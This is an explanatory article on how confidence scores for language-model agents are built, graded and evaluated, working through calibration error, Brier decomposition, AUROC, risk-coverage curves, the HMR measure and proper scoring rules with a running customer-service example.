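# Confidence scores from language-model agents: hand-weighted heuristics and calibration against correctness

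## What an agent's confidence score is and where it comes from

A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely a machine's output is to be right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent text whether or not the content is true, so developers often want a score with each answer. Suppose a customer asks a shop's customer-service assistant to return a pair of headphones. The assistant looks up the order, searches the shop's policy pages and answers "eligible, the return window is 30 days", with a score of 0.85. Another program must then use that score alone to decide whether to issue the refund or queue the case for an employee.

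The assistant here is an agent, a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, read the results and act again before it answers. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) formalize this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. At each step *t*, the agent maps the history so far to an action *a*ₜ (a search, say), and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ (the search results). The full record of actions and observations is the trajectory. A feature is any measurable property of the answer or the trajectory, such as word count or the number of cited passages. For agents that query databases, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) lists features such as the fraction of queries that returned no rows and the number of references to nonexistent tables or columns.

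The program that reads the 0.85 is a gate, a rule that acts on outputs above some threshold and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that without a gate, the operator must either act on every answer, errors included, or have people review every answer, which limits throughput to what the reviewers can handle.

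How much 0.85 is worth to the gate depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are correct. Alves and Vermeersch's small test model got 81% of 10,705 questions right, nearly all of them questions about a supplied passage, and 65% of 8,724 questions from six other datasets. If the shop's assistant is right 81% of the time anyway, a mark of 0.85 adds very little. (A program that printed 0.81 beside every answer would match the facts on average and be no help at all in picking out the bad ones. The first property is calibration, the missing one discrimination.)

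### Three sources of the number

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, but each is the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, not the probability that the whole answer is correct. People therefore have to construct the confidence score, and they do it in three ways.

A developer can compute confidence as a composite score by picking some features *f*, choosing a weight *w* for each by hand, and adding up *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, usually with a cap at 1 or 100. *EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) routes queries with a formula over word count, keyword overlap and answer type, and calls it a heuristic rather than a calibrated score. The rules can also be more elaborate than a weighted sum. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about films. Its software computes the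 confidence from the evidence the agent has recorded, mainly the number of distinct passages behind its verified claims, and the model cannot enter a number of its own.

The developer can also ask the model how confident it is, and the answer is called stated confidence. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), models mark educational assessments against a rubric, and the output form has an extra field containing the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The field comes after the judgment and its justification, so that the model commits to a judgment before rating its confidence.

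The remaining option is a fitted score, which comes from collecting a batch of past outputs, grading each one right or wrong, and using a statistical procedure to find the weights that best predict the grades. Zhang and colleagues reduce each trajectory to 48 features *x* and compute σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where the procedure fits the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Alves and Vermeersch do the same with the 2,304 numbers that make up the model's internal state at the last token of the answer.

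A composite score and a fitted score can therefore have almost the same formula. They differ in whether a developer set the weights by judgment or fitted them to graded outcomes. One kind of score can also be an input to another. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) takes an equally weighted average of the model's stated confidence and the share of three repeat answers that agree with the original. The weights were fixed without looking at any labels, so the average is a composite score that includes stated confidence.

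The term "self-reported" in Meyer and colleagues' title causes some confusion. In the narrow sense, self-reported confidence is a number the model itself writes. In a wider sense, it also includes a score computed by a formula. If the shop's software computes 0.85 from word count and citations, the model never wrote that number, but the system that produced the answer also scored it, and nobody has compared such scores with what turned out to be true. Knafou and colleagues stress that their confidence is "never asked of the model", which rules out the narrow sense. The wider sense still applies, because the software that scores the answer also admitted the evidence and released the answer. A fitted score comes from the vendor's own system too, but its weights were set using somebody's grades of earlier outputs, though not of today's.

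### What the number could be about

Go back to the headphones. The 0.85 might refer to any of these:

- the answer: the return window really is 30 days;
- a step: the search found the policy page that applies to headphones;
- the task: the right customer ends up with the right refund;
- source support: the page that the agent retrieved gives 30 days as the window.

If the agent retrieves last year's page, its answer about the refund window can be wrong even though the page fully supports it. The agent can also get the window right and still fail the task by refunding the wrong order.

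When a model states its confidence, the wording of the prompt determines what the score measures. The scoring prompt in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) includes a reference text and tells the model to give a claim 1.0 if it follows from that text, so the score measures source support. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) contains two nearly identical prompts, one for how certain the model is that a sentence is factually correct and the other for how "internally certain" it is, regardless of whether the sentence is correct. Both produce a number between 0 and 1, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which prompt was used.

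When a formula produces the confidence score, its features determine what the score measures, and the developer may not notice what that is. Asked what food Hannibal Lecter is associated with, Knafou and colleagues' agent answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100. The reference answer was liver with Chianti, so the assessors marked the answer wrong. The evidence was genuine, and the agent had even quoted the film's full line, including the liver. But the score counted passages that had passed an evidence check, so by the team's diagnosis it measured how much the agent had read rather than how well the reading supported the answer. A formula that rewards valid format also measures something other than correctness. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), 68.4% of outputs fitted the required data format, but automated quality checks still flagged many of those.

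Accurate confidence scores for individual steps are not enough to work out the probability that the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that must both succeed for the task to succeed. A single fair coin decides both steps, so they both work on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of ½ on each step is exactly right, but multiplying the two gives ¼ for the task, when the true probability is ½. If step one instead works on heads and step two on tails, each score of ½ is still exactly right and the product is still ¼, but the task never succeeds. The step scores leave out how the failures are related. An agent's steps very often fail together, since each step reads the output of the one before. Zhang and colleagues describe the bad case, in which a wrong choice of tool early on "poisons" everything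 after it and the agent finishes with high confidence in a wrong result. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that the model's token probabilities, summed up over a run, were the weakest of the signals it compared for predicting whether the whole task had succeeded.

(Lin and colleagues add that "this step succeeded" is itself a judgment call. A search that finds nothing may have failed, or may have usefully ruled something out, and which it was can depend on what happens later.)

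### How an output gets its grade

Testing or fitting a confidence score requires a set of outputs that a person or program has marked right or wrong. The three common ways to mark outputs all produce some errors.

The easiest way to grade an output is to compare it with a reference answer. For passage questions, Alves and Vermeersch accept an answer that contains the reference word for word, provided it is no longer than five times the reference's length or the reference's length plus fifteen tokens, whichever is larger. The length limit stops a model from passing by copying out the whole passage. If an answer fails this test, the rule measures word overlap by F1, which balances the share of the answer's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the answer, and accepts a score of 0.8 or above. The rule is sensible, but its results still depend on how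 many phrasings the dataset's annotators wrote down. The test questions had 1.7 distinct references on average, and when Alves and Vermeersch graded against only one, the base rate fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

The reference answer can also be wrong, and Meyer and colleagues note that a correct, high-confidence answer marked as an error looks exactly like overconfidence. For two models on 100 trivia questions, they checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked as an error. They overturned seven of those marks and threw out one disputed question, which raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for the other. One reference answer listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was correct.

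Executed tests, in which a program runs the output and checks the result, seem more objective, but human reviewers may still reject output that passes. The best-known example of such testing for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers.

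Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% had tests with this flaw. In a small check, METR found it on only one issue in 27. The two figures are probably compatible, because OpenAI focused on problems with frequent failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, including some whose tests are too strict and some whose tests cover too little to catch incomplete fixes.

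When a confidence score is used as a gate, bad labels can let through far more wrong answers than intended. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied agents that turn a question into a database query. The usual test runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query. They set a threshold meant to keep the share of questions that receive a wrong answer at 10%. Two database experts, who could not see the test results, then judged the answers of two models and put the shares at 20.0% and 17.2%. A stricter test, on many databases instead of one, also disagreed with the experts, who found fault with only about 36% of the answers it rejected and with 15 to 18% of those it accepted.

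The remaining option is a judge, human or machine. Human judges disagree with one another and with earlier decisions. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge because it is cheap. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs against human experts and found 90–95% agreement. But when Meyer and colleagues used a judge model on biographical claims, it marked 20 out of 100 as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those 20.

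### What the number is for

The most common use of the score is the one at the shop, deciding whether to accept the agent's answer or escalate it to a reviewer. If the score *p* really is the probability that the answer is right, the program can calculate which option costs less on average. Suppose a wrong action costs *L*, a review costs *r*, and the reviewer is right with probability *q*. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and escalating costs *r* + (1 − *q*)*L*, so the program should act when *p* exceeds *q* − *r*/*L*. If a wrong refund costs $40, a review costs $2, and employees are right 98% of the time, the threshold is 0.93 and the headphones case goes to the review queue. If a mistake costs only $5, the threshold drops to 0.58 and the program pays the refund.

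In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), the same quantities (confidence, the expert's reliability and the penalty for asking) determine whether a model should consult an expert. The experiment holds the question and the confidence estimate fixed and checks whether the model's choices follow changes in the expected score. All seven models tested kept consulting an expert in cases where doing so guaranteed a lower score, which is a reason to do the calculation in ordinary code. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) also treats escalation as weighing confidence against explicit costs.

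The arithmetic requires the score to be a true probability, at least near the threshold. An operator with a few hundred graded outputs can instead choose a target error rate and set the threshold at the score above which past outputs met it. This method only requires the score to rank good outputs above bad ones, on any scale, with enough distinct values to place the threshold. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that passes cases from a fast model to a slow one and then to a person, sets its thresholds this way.

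Using confidence scores to choose between agents, or between several attempts by one agent, works only if a 90 from one means the same as a 90 from another. Knafou and colleagues' best official entry relied on this when it ran each question three or four times and kept the answer with the highest confidence. If one of two agents habitually scores its answers ten points higher, its answer will sometimes be chosen over a better one from the other agent, even if each agent ranks its own answers perfectly.

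Showing the score to a user is its most demanding use, because a person will read "85%" as the probability of whatever they care about. Meyer and colleagues warn that people may overtrust a precise figure even when the scores are accurate on average, though they did not test this.

Developers disagree about where the score should come from. Some favour a hand-weighted formula, which they think can produce a usable score from a few observable features, using rules anyone can read and almost no computation, without relying on the model's self-assessment. Others would ask the agent, because they think the model has information about its own uncertainty that counts of words or citations can't capture. A third group would fit the score to graded outcomes, because they think a score should be read as a probability of being right only after it has been compared with such outcomes.

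## How to measure whether a score tracks correctness

Suppose the shop grades 100 of its assistant's answers and finds that 80 are correct. It has two confidence scores to choose from. Score A is 0.8 for every answer. Score B is 0.7 for 60 answers, all correct, and 0.5 for the other 40, of which 20 are correct.

Whether score A or score B looks better depends on the measure. Score A gives every answer the base rate, which is accurate, but a gate using it can only release all 100 answers or none. A gate using score B can release 60 answers with no errors, but B's score of 0.7 for those answers is too low, since all of them are correct.

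### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, the share of correct answers among those scored *p* is also *p*. Of the answers scored 0.6, about 60% should be right. The usual summary of how far a score falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the *n* answers into bins of similar score. For each bin *k*, which holds *n*ₖ answers, take the gap between the accuracy *a*ₖ and the mean score *c*ₖ, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

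ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Score A puts every answer in one bin, where accuracy and mean score are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. Score B differs from accuracy by 0.3 for 60 answers and matches it for the other 40, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. A shop that looked only at ECE would choose A, even though it can't use that score.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a uniformly confident system can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, the model's stated confidence tied for the lowest ECE but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

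### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower average loss is better. Score A's loss is 0.04 on each correct answer and 0.64 on each wrong one, which averages to 0.16. Score B's loss is 0.09 on each of its 60 sure answers and 0.25 on each of the other 40, which averages to 0.154. B's average is only slightly better, which seems odd given how much more useful B is.

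A formula that Allan Murphy published in a meteorology journal in 1973 explains the narrow margin. It splits the Brier score into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Writing *ā* for the base rate, the parts are:

- reliability = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)², the same gap that ECE measures, but squared (lower is better);
- resolution = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*a*ₖ − *ā*)², how far the accuracy of each bin lies from the base rate (higher is better);
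- uncertainty = *ā*(1 − *ā*), which is the same for every score on the same answers.

(The split is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same score, as they do here. Otherwise small terms for the variation within bins are left over.)

For score A, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. For score B, reliability is 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.054 and resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so the sum is 0.054 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.154. B's information about which answers are right lowers the sum by 0.06, but its miscalibrated labels raise it by 0.054.

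B's labels are easy to fix. Replacing every 0.7 with 1.0 lowers B's reliability term and ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.10. Relabelling can't improve A's Brier score, because it can only turn the constant 0.8 into another constant *c*, which gives a score of 0.16 + (*c* − 0.8)², and that is lowest when *c* is 0.8. Relabelling uses only the score, so it can't separate answers that have the same score.

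The standard relabelling method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers *a* and *b* to graded answers and replaces *p* with σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*), where logit(*p*) is the log of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). As long as *a* is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. A developer with graded answers can therefore fix poor calibration easily, but poor resolution is harder to fix because the developer has to find new information to put into the score.

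### Ranking

AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. (The name is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is another way to compute the same number.)

With 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under score A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Under score B, the 60 correct answers at 0.7 rank above all 20 wrong ones, which accounts for 1,200 pairs. The 20 correct answers at 0.5 tie with the 20 wrong ones, which accounts for the other 400. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 200)/1,600 = 0.875.

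AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare rankings on different scales but can't detect poorly calibrated values. If B's two values were 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.7 and 0.5, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but a program that compared those values with a cost-based threshold would send every answer to review.

AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, most of which an operator would never use. In Alves and Vermeersch, four scores had the same AUROC of 0.80, but when the released answers had to be 95% accurate, one score allowed 22.7% of the answers to be released and another only 9.0%. Meeting a high accuracy target depends on how few wrong answers get the very highest scores, which has little effect on AUROC.

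### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of answers a gate releases, and selective risk is the error rate among the released answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes selective risk as the expected loss on accepted answers divided by the probability of acceptance. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces out the risk-coverage curve. Score B's curve has two points, zero risk at 60% coverage and 20% risk at 100% coverage, while Score A's curve has only the second point.

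The area under this curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If a score ranks answers at random, its expected risk at every level of coverage is the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this error rate as its baseline. Here the baseline and A's area are both 0.20. B's area is about 0.047 if the 40 tied answers enter in random order. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of about 0.021, because the 20 wrong answers still enter after all the correct ones.

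Some researchers subtract the area of the perfect ranking to try to measure ranking alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points to work showing that the difference (called excess AURC) still depends on the system's overall accuracy, and argues that selective risk shouldn't be averaged over thresholds. One reason for caution is that an error raises the risk at every coverage level that includes it, and raises it most when few answers are included. With 100 answers, an error ranked first adds roughly seven times as much to the area as an error ranked fiftieth.

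Tied scores can also distort AURC. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing implementation added answers one at a time even when their scores were equal, so the result depended on their arbitrary order. Score A is the same for every answer. This implementation could therefore give it an area of 0.021, the same as a perfect ranking, if the file listed the correct answers first, and 0.52 if it listed the wrong answers first. A second implementation let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the score could reach, which favours scores with many ties at the top. An implementation can avoid both problems by adding tied answers all at once and extending the risk at the lowest reachable coverage down to zero coverage.

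Coverage at a target accuracy is the share of answers an operator can release at the most lenient threshold that meets the target. It is the measure closest to what an operator wants to know. At a target of 95%, coverage is 60% for B and zero for A.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | B with 0.7 relabelled as 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
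| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.154 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 0% | 60% | 60% |

### The harmonic mean of rewards

Knafou and colleagues built their film-question agent for the R2C2 task at NTCIR-19, a competition where teams' systems submit answers with confidence scores. The organisers rank the confidence scores by the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR), a less common measure. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains that they chose it because ordinary calibration measures don't distinguish a system that is too sure of its wrong answers from one that is not sure enough of its right ones, and the two faults may need different remedies.

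HMR has one part for each fault. *R*ᵤ is the mean confidence on right answers, and *R*ₒ is the mean doubt on wrong answers, that is, 1 minus the mean confidence on them. Then

HMR = 2*R*ᵤ*R*ₒ / (*R*ᵤ + *R*ₒ)

HMR is the harmonic mean of *R*ᵤ and *R*ₒ, which is pulled towards the lower of the two. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. By convention, *R*ₒ is 1 if a system has no wrong answers, and *R*ᵤ is 1 if it has no right ones. Score A has *R*ᵤ = 0.8 and *R*ₒ = 0.2, for an HMR of 0.32. Score B has *R*ᵤ = 0.65 and *R*ₒ = 0.5, for an HMR of about 0.57.

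The original argument for HMR, from Sakai's *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2024), is that making a score worse should never improve its evaluation. This can happen with ECE but not with HMR. In one of Sakai's examples, a bin holds three answers scored 0.4, two of them correct, so the mean score is below the accuracy. Raising the wrong answer's score to 0.6 brings the mean closer to the accuracy, and the ECE over all nine answers in the example improves from 0.178 to 0.156.

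The Brier score passes the same test when each answer has a single score, because lowering the score of a right answer or raising that of a wrong one always increases the squared error. Sakai lists it as failing, but the counterexample uses the version that scores probabilities for all six possible answers. For single scores, then, HMR improves on the Brier score only by measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

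HMR also has a serious flaw. A system that attaches the same confidence *c* to every answer has *R*ᵤ = *c* and *R*ₒ = 1 − *c*, so its HMR is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which is largest at *c* = 0.5. As Knafou and colleagues point out, a constant 50% therefore gets an HMR of exactly 0.5 whatever the answers are, provided at least one is right and at least one is wrong. Changing Score A's confidence from 0.8, which matches its accuracy, to 0.5, which doesn't, would raise its HMR from 0.32 to 0.5. A system that got every question wrong with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect 1.0.

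Knafou and colleagues propose multiplying HMR by accuracy to get accHMR. The system that is always wrong then gets 0, and a system with a constant confidence of 50% gets half its accuracy. They proposed this after several runs in the competition combined a high HMR with an accuracy near one half, and it is a sensible way to rank whole question-answering systems. It is less suitable for judging the confidence score itself. A system with 95% accuracy and a constant confidence of 50% has an accHMR of 0.475, which is higher than the 0.45 for score B, even though a gate could use score B.

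The multiplication also leaves an incentive to misstate confidence. Moving Score A to 0.5 still improves its result. Marking Score B's 40 uncertain answers 0 instead of 0.5 raises its HMR from 0.57 to 0.69, even though half of those answers are right.

### Proper scoring rules and scores for each step

A measure under which an honest probability gets the best expected result is called a proper scoring rule. It is *strictly* proper if only the honest probability does. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer is right with probability *q* and the score is *p*, the expected loss is

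*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and the right-hand side is smallest only at *p* = *q*. The log score, which is ln *p* for a right answer and ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. Plain absolute error isn't. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42 and a score of 1.0 has only 0.30, so exaggeration pays.

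An agent can also issue a score at every step of a run, so that a person can step in before it finishes. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend proper scoring to this case. At step *t* the agent reports *F*ₜ, the probability that the task will eventually succeed given everything that has happened so far. The honest value *q*ₜ is the share of successes one would see by restarting many times from that exact point. It can fall after a bad action and rise after a useful search. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

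TPS = Σₜ *w*ₜ *S*(*F*ₜ, *Y*)

where *Y* is the final outcome, *S* is any strictly proper rule, and the weights *w*ₜ are positive and fixed in advance. By default the weights decline steadily, so a four-step run has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, on the view that early misjudgments shape everything later.

TPS is strictly proper because, at each step, reporting anything other than *q*ₜ carries an expected penalty that is never negative given the history, and a sum of these penalties with positive weights is zero only if every penalty is zero. This holds even when the steps are dependent, as an agent's steps almost always are.

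Collapsing the run's scores into one number and taking its Brier score is a more obvious approach, but it can reward dishonest reports. Suppose an agent's honest probability of being correct is 0.5 after the first step of a two-step run and either 0.7 or 0.3 after the second. The honest average is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the best final estimate. An agent that reports 0.5 and then 0.9 (or 0.1) averages 0.7 (or 0.3) and scores better than the honest agent. Taking the minimum also allows dishonesty, because an agent can report 1.0 at the first step without penalty. Using only the last score makes it optimal to report that score honestly, but places no constraint on the earlier ones.

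Raghu and colleagues used 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, to test how much the choice of measure matters. The model's stated confidence was mostly near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.010, well within the noise, but improved the log version of TPS by 5.67 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm), or about 43 standard errors. Before scaling, the stated scores did 5.66 nats worse than reporting the base rate every time, and afterwards they did 0.008 nats better.

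Part of that gap probably reflects how harshly the log rule penalizes confident errors. For a failed run, the penalty is 3.0 nats at a score of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99, and infinite at 1.00 unless the software caps it. Still, AUROC alone did not show that the raw scores were worse than useless as probabilities. The 0.008 also shows that the rescaling had almost no information to recover.

Runs that never finish also complicate the measurement. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Raghu and colleagues kept 308 runs after removing those that ended in malformed output. Of these, 145 hit the step limit before their success could be determined. The unfinished runs averaged 30.0 steps against 9.88 for the finished ones, so they were probably the harder tasks, yet the agent's stated confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Scoring only finished runs would leave these tasks, nearly half the sample,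 out of the test.

The exact solution is to estimate the chance that each unfinished run would have succeeded and weight success and failure accordingly. Raghu and colleagues used a simpler solution on WebShop, counting every unfinished run as a failure. This changes the question to whether the agent succeeds within the limit, which is arguably what an operator wants to know.

Pooling scores from different steps of a run can also hide miscalibration. Lin and colleagues computed calibration error separately at checkpoints along runs of up to 50 steps, and found overconfidence late in the runs that disappeared when they averaged over all checkpoints.

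### Where the measurements go wrong

ECE depends on how the analyst bins the answers. A terrible score that gives 0.7 to the 60 sure answers and 0.95 to the 40 coin flips has an ECE of 0.36 with ten bins of equal width. With two, all 100 answers land in the upper bin, where the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0. Bins that are too narrow make ECE too high. If A's scores differed slightly in the third decimal place and every answer had its own bin, each right answer would show a gap of about 0.2 and each wrong one about 0.8. The ECE would then be about 0.32, even though A is well calibrated.

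Stated confidence is especially awkward to bin because models use so few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins.

Researchers have several remedies:

- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and sets the number of bins by a formula, which gives 11 for 1,000 answers.
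- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
- *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports the error under several bin counts and both kinds of bin.
- *V-ECE* (2026) drops bins altogether and trains a classifier to predict whether each score is too high or too low. The classifier's mistakes matter little where the score is nearly calibrated.

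Equal-count bins don't suit scores with many ties. They would split A's 100 identical scores into arbitrary groups of ten and give an ECE of about 0.09. When a score takes only a few values, the simplest choice is one bin per value.

Every measure of ranking compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on the smaller group. Score B's apparently excellent ranking rests on only 20 wrong answers. If a second grader decided that just one of the 60 sure answers was wrong, the AUROC would fall from 0.875 to 0.85. Coverage at a 99% accuracy target would fall from 60% to zero, since 59 out of 60 is only 98.3%. Even if all 60 grades are right, a group with a true error rate of 5% would still produce 60 correct answers in a row about one time in 20. Relabelling 0.7 as exactly 1.0 is therefore rash, and something like 0.97 would be safer.

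This problem is worst for accurate systems because they give few wrong answers. Knafou and colleagues' best official run had five wrong answers out of 64, so the overconfidence half of its HMR averages only five numbers. Regrading just the "fava beans" answer as correct would raise the HMR by about 0.08. On a subset of 164 questions, the AUROC of Alves and Vermeersch's main score had a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.70, too wide to tell whether the score beat its rivals there.

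**Repeated templates.** The usual error bars assume that each answer is independent evidence. Suppose the 60 sure answers all came from customers asking "Can I return my …?" about different products, and the assistant answered every one from the same policy page. The answers would tend to be right or wrong together, so 60 correct answers would be much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones.

A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost when outcomes are correlated. If *n* answers come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, the answers carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, 100 answers split evenly among ten templates, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 18 independent answers.

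The bootstrap estimates error bars by recomputing a measure on thousands of random resamples of the data. The error bars are reliable only if the resampling draws whole groups of related questions, such as all those built from one template. Alves and Vermeersch drew single answers, though many of their questions share a passage, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. They did keep all questions about the same article on one side of the split between fitting and testing. Without that precaution, a fitted score can do well by relying on features of a template that appears on both sides.

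The claim that B can release 60 answers without error is flawed because its threshold was chosen and tested on the same 100 grades. Searching for the most lenient threshold that reaches a target favours thresholds that reach it by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* guards against this by checking the error rate on held-out data.

Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold on nine tenths of their answers and tested it on the remaining tenth. For a linear model that scored answers from their text, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on the held-out answers, nearly double the intended error rate. That threshold let through only about 300 of the 10,705 answers (2.8%), so its position depended on about nine errors. Their main score let through 38% of the answers at the same target and still met it on the held-out answers.

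## The case for a hand-weighted formula

Every measure of a score's quality requires graded answers, and the shop has none on the day it switches its assistant on. A composite score can be used from the first customer because the developer supplies the weights. Defenders answer the worry that these weights are made up by arguing that such weights do surprisingly well under certain conditions. They add that a formula takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect.

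### From features to a score

Statisticians built composite indicators long before language models existed, mostly to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists the usual steps: choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, weight and combine them, and test how much the result depends on those choices. It also recommends correlating the finished index with other measures, and for a confidence score the relevant measure is correctness.

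Guérard, Almasi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History*, follow the first few steps closely. Their tool helps the editors of a history journal. A language model takes each comment by a peer reviewer, reads passages retrieved from the paper under review, and labels the comment as supported, partially supported, not supported or lacking evidence. The confidence score is

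0.15*R* + 0.25*M* + 0.45*E* + 0.15*S*

*R* is the average similarity between the comment and the retrieved passages, *M* is the strength of the model's own judgment, *E* is how directly the passages address the comment, and *S* is the share of the paper's sections that the passages come from. Each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the score stays between 0 and 1 without a cap. *E* has the largest weight because the project is mainly about whether the passages are relevant to the comment. This reason comes from the tool's purpose, not from data, and Guérard and colleagues say later versions should test the weights.

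Across 80 comments, the mean score was 0.837 for those labelled "supported" and 0.463 for those labelled "not supported". *E* accounts for 0.33 of that 0.37 gap. Guérard and colleagues see the pattern as consistent with their choice of weights, but the model assigned the labels itself. Editors judged 80 of the model's decisions and found 56 correct, 13 mostly correct, 3 partly correct and 8 incorrect, but the analysis does not compare the scores with those verdicts. A correct "not supported" label will still tend to have a low score, so the score is closer to a measure of source support than to the probability that the label is right.

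### Adding and multiplying

In a weighted sum, a strong feature makes up for a weak one. The OECD handbook calls this compensability and warns that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions". Suppose the shop averages three features: whether the assistant found the order, whether its answer has the right format, and whether a policy page supports the answer. If the first two are 1 and the third is 0, the score is 0.67, although the assistant has no basis for what it told the customer. If the shop multiplies the features instead, the score is 0.

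Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Schema Contracts*, use a product. Their agent answers questions from a mixture of tables, documents and a graph of linked records, and its confidence is

*c* = *c*(link) × *c*(node) × *c*(ground)

The link factor is 1.0 if the agent's plan used a single tool, and lower if it combined several. The node factor measures how well the conditions in the question, such as a company name or a year, match the data. Each condition scores 1.0 for an exact match and 0.8 for a match with only part of the text, and the factor is the lowest score. The grounding factor is 1.0 if the answer exactly matches a structured record, 0.9 if a passage supports it, 0.7 if a passage partly supports it, and 0 if nothing supports it.

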